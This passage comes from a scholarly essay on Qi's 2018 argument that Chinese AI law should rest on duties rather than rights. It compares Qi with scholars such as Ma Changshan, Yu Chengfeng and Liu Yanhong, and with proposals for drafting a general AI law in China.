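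The greater danger is that officials will define the good. The 2022 rules already require providers to uphold "mainstream" values and guide algorithms towards the good (向善), and the 2023 measures require them to uphold core socialist values. Dai makes Communist Party leadership the first principle of the state's duty to protect human rights. A citizen who disagrees with the official idea of the good may have to appeal to the authorities who hold it.

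Qi's best defence would be to treat individual dignity as the good. Qi's objection to making people into objects suggests this reading, as does the 2025 article on automated administration, in which Qi insists that law must remain centred on human beings. But this is again a reconstruction. Qi speaks only of "balancing", which allows the good to outweigh an individual's rights in some cases. A safer rule would let the good limit the rights of companies but never the basic rights of individuals. However, Qi would then have revised the priority of rights only for companies and kept it for individuals.

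## How the article figures in Chinese debates on AI law

In the abstract, Qi does not specify who should bear the new duties or what the good consists of. There is little verified evidence that later scholars discussed the 2018 article, let alone agreed on how to interpret these points.

### The citation record

The only clear citation is in Song and Zhao's survey of digital law research. It is to Qi's later article, published in 2022, on the turn from rights to duties; the survey does not cite the 2018 article. Song and Zhao present Qi's view as part of what most researchers think about law in a digital society, but their footnote cites only Qi's article. They neither dispute the view nor develop it. Song works at Shandong University, where Qi has a part-time post, so the citation doesn't show that the idea has spread widely.

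The publisher's page for the English version listed no citations in December 2025. That count does not measure citations of the Chinese original, which Chinese scholars are more likely to cite.

Timing explains some of the missing citations to Qi. Ma Changshan's article on legal change, like Qi's, appeared in its journal's fourth issue of 2018, and Yu Chengfeng had published on the same subject a few months earlier. Neither Ma nor Yu cites Qi, and neither could be expected to. The similarities among the three articles are evidence that the scholars shared a concern, not that they influenced one another.

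In Qi's field, human rights, the debate has mostly been about adding rights. Song and Zhao describe a dispute over "digital human rights". Zhang Wenxian, the advocate of the rights standard, defended the new concept in 2019. Ma went further and counted these rights as a fourth generation of human rights. Liu Zhiqiang replied that they only add digital content to the second generation, the economic and social rights. A middle group sees them as an upgrade of older rights. Song and Zhao do not cite Qi on this question. If Qi is right about rights disability, adding another right may not help people much, whichever generation it belongs to.

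### Ma Changshan: a contest among three parties

Ma's view of private power is close to Qi's. Taobao, JD and Tencent write rules, punish those who break them and settle hundreds of thousands of disputes a year. Consumers must usually accept a platform's terms as a whole or go without.

Ma also shows how software can change people's rights while the law stays the same. A person at the kerb may still hail a taxi, but the driver has already accepted an order through an app. Someone without ticket-buying software still has a place in the queue, but others use the software to jump ahead. Both are good examples of a changed legal scene and come close to rights disability.

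Qi and Ma disagree about the state. Ma argues that public power grows along with private power, because governments use the same technology to watch and regulate people. He describes a contest among public power, private power and private rights, in which any two may join against the third. The state and consumers may act together against monopolies, the state and platforms may cooperate to keep private rights in check, and platforms and users may resist the state together. Ma doesn't say that one danger is always the greatest, which fits the Chinese evidence better than Qi's fixed ranking of dangers.

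Hao Zhibin (郝志斌, 2023), in *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制* ("Risk scenes in algorithmic administration and their legal regulation"), uses the same three terms and proposes regulating private rights, public power and private power as a whole. Zhou Shangjun and Huang Dejun (周尚君、黄德俊, 2026), in *数字权力的“第三领域”属性* ("Digital power as a 'third field'"), go further. They reject the division into public and private and think that digital power belongs to a field of its own. If they are right, Qi's contrast between vertical and horizontal power also needs revision, since it depends on each exercise of power clearly belonging to one side.

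Ma's article also contains a warning about Qi's remedy. Ma points out that platforms' legal duties to verify names, review content and assist enforcement also give them power over their users. A duty can therefore strengthen the private power that Qi wants to restrain. Much depends on what the company must inspect, since a lender gains no power over borrowers by testing its own model.

Ma and Qi also propose different remedies. Ma expects platforms to make most of the detailed rules, while the state gives general guidance, mainly punishes wrongdoing afterwards, and reserves prevention for a few high-risk fields. Ma relies on users to keep platforms honest by complaining, suing and criticising, but by Qi's account these users cannot make their rights effective. Qi's duties have an advantage here because they would apply before anyone complains.

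Ma also thinks that robots will inevitably gain legal status, which Qi does not advocate.

### Yu Chengfeng: could code replace law?

Yu Chengfeng (余成峰, 2018), in *法律的“死亡”* ("The 'death' of law"), asks whether law will keep any function of its own. Yu follows the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom law's function is to keep expectations stable even when people disappoint them. If a tenant stops paying rent, for example, a court orders the tenant to pay rather than concluding that landlords should expect less. Yu calls this "deep non-learning" (深度不学习), in contrast to machine learning, which adjusts to new data.

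According to Yu, law works this way because learning used to take too much effort. A court has to decide even when the facts are unclear, and it cannot run an experiment for every dispute. Ownership also saves effort, since an owner doesn't have to negotiate with everyone else over who may use the property.

Cheap computing weakens this reason for fixed rules. Yu describes three levels of control: punishment makes people afraid to break the law, software in a car can make speeding impossible, and a smart contract, a program that carries out a deal once its conditions are met, can make the law unnecessary for that deal. Yu presents the "death" of law as a prospect that would arrive when the time between a new problem and a new rule shrinks to almost nothing.

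Yu agrees with Qi that algorithms are becoming a source of order and that the state is losing its monopoly on rules. Different platforms can own different algorithms, which may serve commercial aims without any democratic check. A year later, in 2019, Yu came closer to Qi's concern with private power in an article on how information companies use intellectual property law to dominate the production and consumption of information across borders. Yu also urges China to rebuild its legal system, and so assumes that law has a future.

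However, Yu's argument counts against Qi's remedy as much as against the doctrine Qi criticises. Duties are fixed norms, just as rights are, so if learning systems replace fixed norms, the obligations standard will disappear along with the rights standard.

Yu and Qi also value rights differently. Yu wants the constitution and rights to keep protecting equality, anonymity and privacy, because fixed principles can stop a system from sacrificing people to efficiency. Qi wants to balance the priority of rights with the good. Yu's article suggests that a system built to learn could then turn "the good" into a total of pleasures and pains and adjust people's rights to increase it, a risk Qi would need to rule out.

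Ma reports a case that counts against the idea that code can replace law. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers from private companies put more than 900 incorrect rules into the public benefits system of the US state of Colorado, and thousands of people were treated unfairly. The rules were incorrect because they departed from the written law, so if the code had been the only law, nobody could have called them a mistake. The case supports Qi's view that law and algorithms exist side by side, provided that courts can hold the algorithm to the law.

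### Liu Yanhong: is there anything new for legal theory?

The criminal law scholar Liu Yanhong (刘艳红, 2019) rejects much of this talk of transformation in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in AI legal research"). Liu holds that AI has not challenged basic legal theory or doctrine, and that lawyers only have to work out how to apply what they already know in new settings, for instance how a technology changes people's duty of care.

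Liu first complains that scholars call ordinary machines AI. One writer discussed theft from cash machines as a problem of the AI age, although China has had cash machines since 1987. Scholars also mistake publicity for legal problems. After Saudi Arabia made the robot Sophia a citizen in 2017, some asked whether taking it apart would be murder.

Finally, Liu accuses them of proposing new laws without asking whether these fit the legal system. Those who would punish robots suggest deleting the robots' data or changing their programs. Liu replies that repair shops do this to electronic devices every day, and that it cannot punish a machine that feels no pain.

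Liu does not name Qi, and these examples mostly miss Qi's argument, which concerns power over people rather than the guilt of robots. But Liu's general conclusion does contradict Qi's argument, because whether law rests on rights or duties is among the most basic questions in legal theory. Liu's complaint about loose concepts also applies to some extent to Qi's abstract, which uses "Intelligent Leviathan" and "rights disability" without defining them.

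Qi could reply by pointing to Liu's concession that developers can build prejudice and commercial interests into an opaque algorithm, and that this makes redress much harder to obtain. That difficulty is close to rights disability. A theory centred on rights assumes that people can usually discover a breach and prove it. Qi could say that if technology makes that assumption false for whole groups, the problem is not only in how the theory is applied.

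Liu can still reply, with good reason, that legislators can shift the burden of proof or require safety tests without changing the foundation of law, and that they have done both. This reply defeats Qi's proposal if it means replacing rights with duties as the foundation of law, but not if it means using duties only as a legal technique, which Liu has no obvious reason to reject.

In 2024 Song and Zhao still listed "academic bubbles" among the field's problems. They divide digital law research into work that applies technology to law, work on the legal problems technology causes, and work that tries to replace the basic logic of modern law. They expect the mainstream to stay with the first two for a long time. Qi's argument is closest to the third and most ambitious kind, which may help explain why it is hard to find scholars who build on it.

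### The argument over a general AI law

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, planned to submit a draft AI law to the national legislature's standing committee. Two groups of scholars wrote drafts of their own, which Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024) discuss in the expert forum *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"). None of the contributors mentions Qi, but they discuss several of Qi's questions in practical form.

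The drafts' chapters reflect the choice between rights and duties. The scholars' draft, which Zhang Linghan presents, has a chapter on individuals' rights to equality, information, privacy and refusal. It also requires special features for people who struggle with digital tools. The Model AI Law 2.0 has a chapter on the duties of developers and providers, and none of the six chapters that Zhou Hui describes is specifically about individual rights. The drafts differ in emphasis, since the scholars' draft also imposes duties.

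Horizontal power also appears in Han Xuzhi's proposal that the law should concentrate on relations between parties with unequal digital capability. Han would leave private and household uses of AI to the Civil Code. The forum also discusses the state's use of AI and doesn't treat companies as the main threat. Yang Jianjun wants limits on the use of AI in law enforcement, and the scholars' draft has provisions on AI in administration and the courts.

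The contributors worry more about how to regulate AI without holding back Chinese industry, a question missing from Qi's abstract. Zhang Linghan writes that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, and wants lighter duties for providers. Cheng Ying, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, warns that identical duties for every company can give large ones an advantage, because small ones know less about the rules. This is a serious problem for Qi, since badly designed duties could increase the power of the biggest companies. The Model AI Law offers a partial solution by requiring only services with enough users to register with the authorities, except for a list of activities that need a permit.

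These drafts address the good through their provisions on ethics. The scholars' draft puts ethics review ahead of all its other principles, to keep AI development in line with society's values. Under the Model AI Law, the government's AI authority would set up the expert committee on ethics, which gives some support to the worry that officials would end up defining the good.

China was still preparing its AI law in June 2026, when Sun Xiaoxia (孫笑俠, 2026) wrote in *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation") that the country would move ahead with drafting. Sun therefore sees the overall approach to regulation as the key question.

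Sun thinks fear of risk should not dominate the law. Critics often group together discrimination, job losses, privacy leaks and superintelligence, although several risks are less likely to occur together than any one of them is to occur.

Sun would instead fit the rules to a system's capability (能), its intelligence (智) and its task (事). Capability is what the system can do, while intelligence is how well it can judge, explain itself and correct its own mistakes. The main danger is a capable system with poor judgement doing a task that needs good judgement. An autonomous model that cannot explain itself may do little harm in a game but more in a hospital or a court. Responsibility would stay mainly with the people and companies that develop, deploy or use the system.

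For finance, Sun puts audits, fair procedure and protection against discrimination ahead of efficiency, which would help the hairdresser whose loan application failed. The courier's case is harder, because a dispatch system may suit its task perfectly and still let the company control the courier's route, pay and next day's orders. Sun makes labour protection a minimum condition in fields where efficiency comes first, such as industry. But the test compares a machine with its task, while Qi asks how much power the machine gives its owner over other people.
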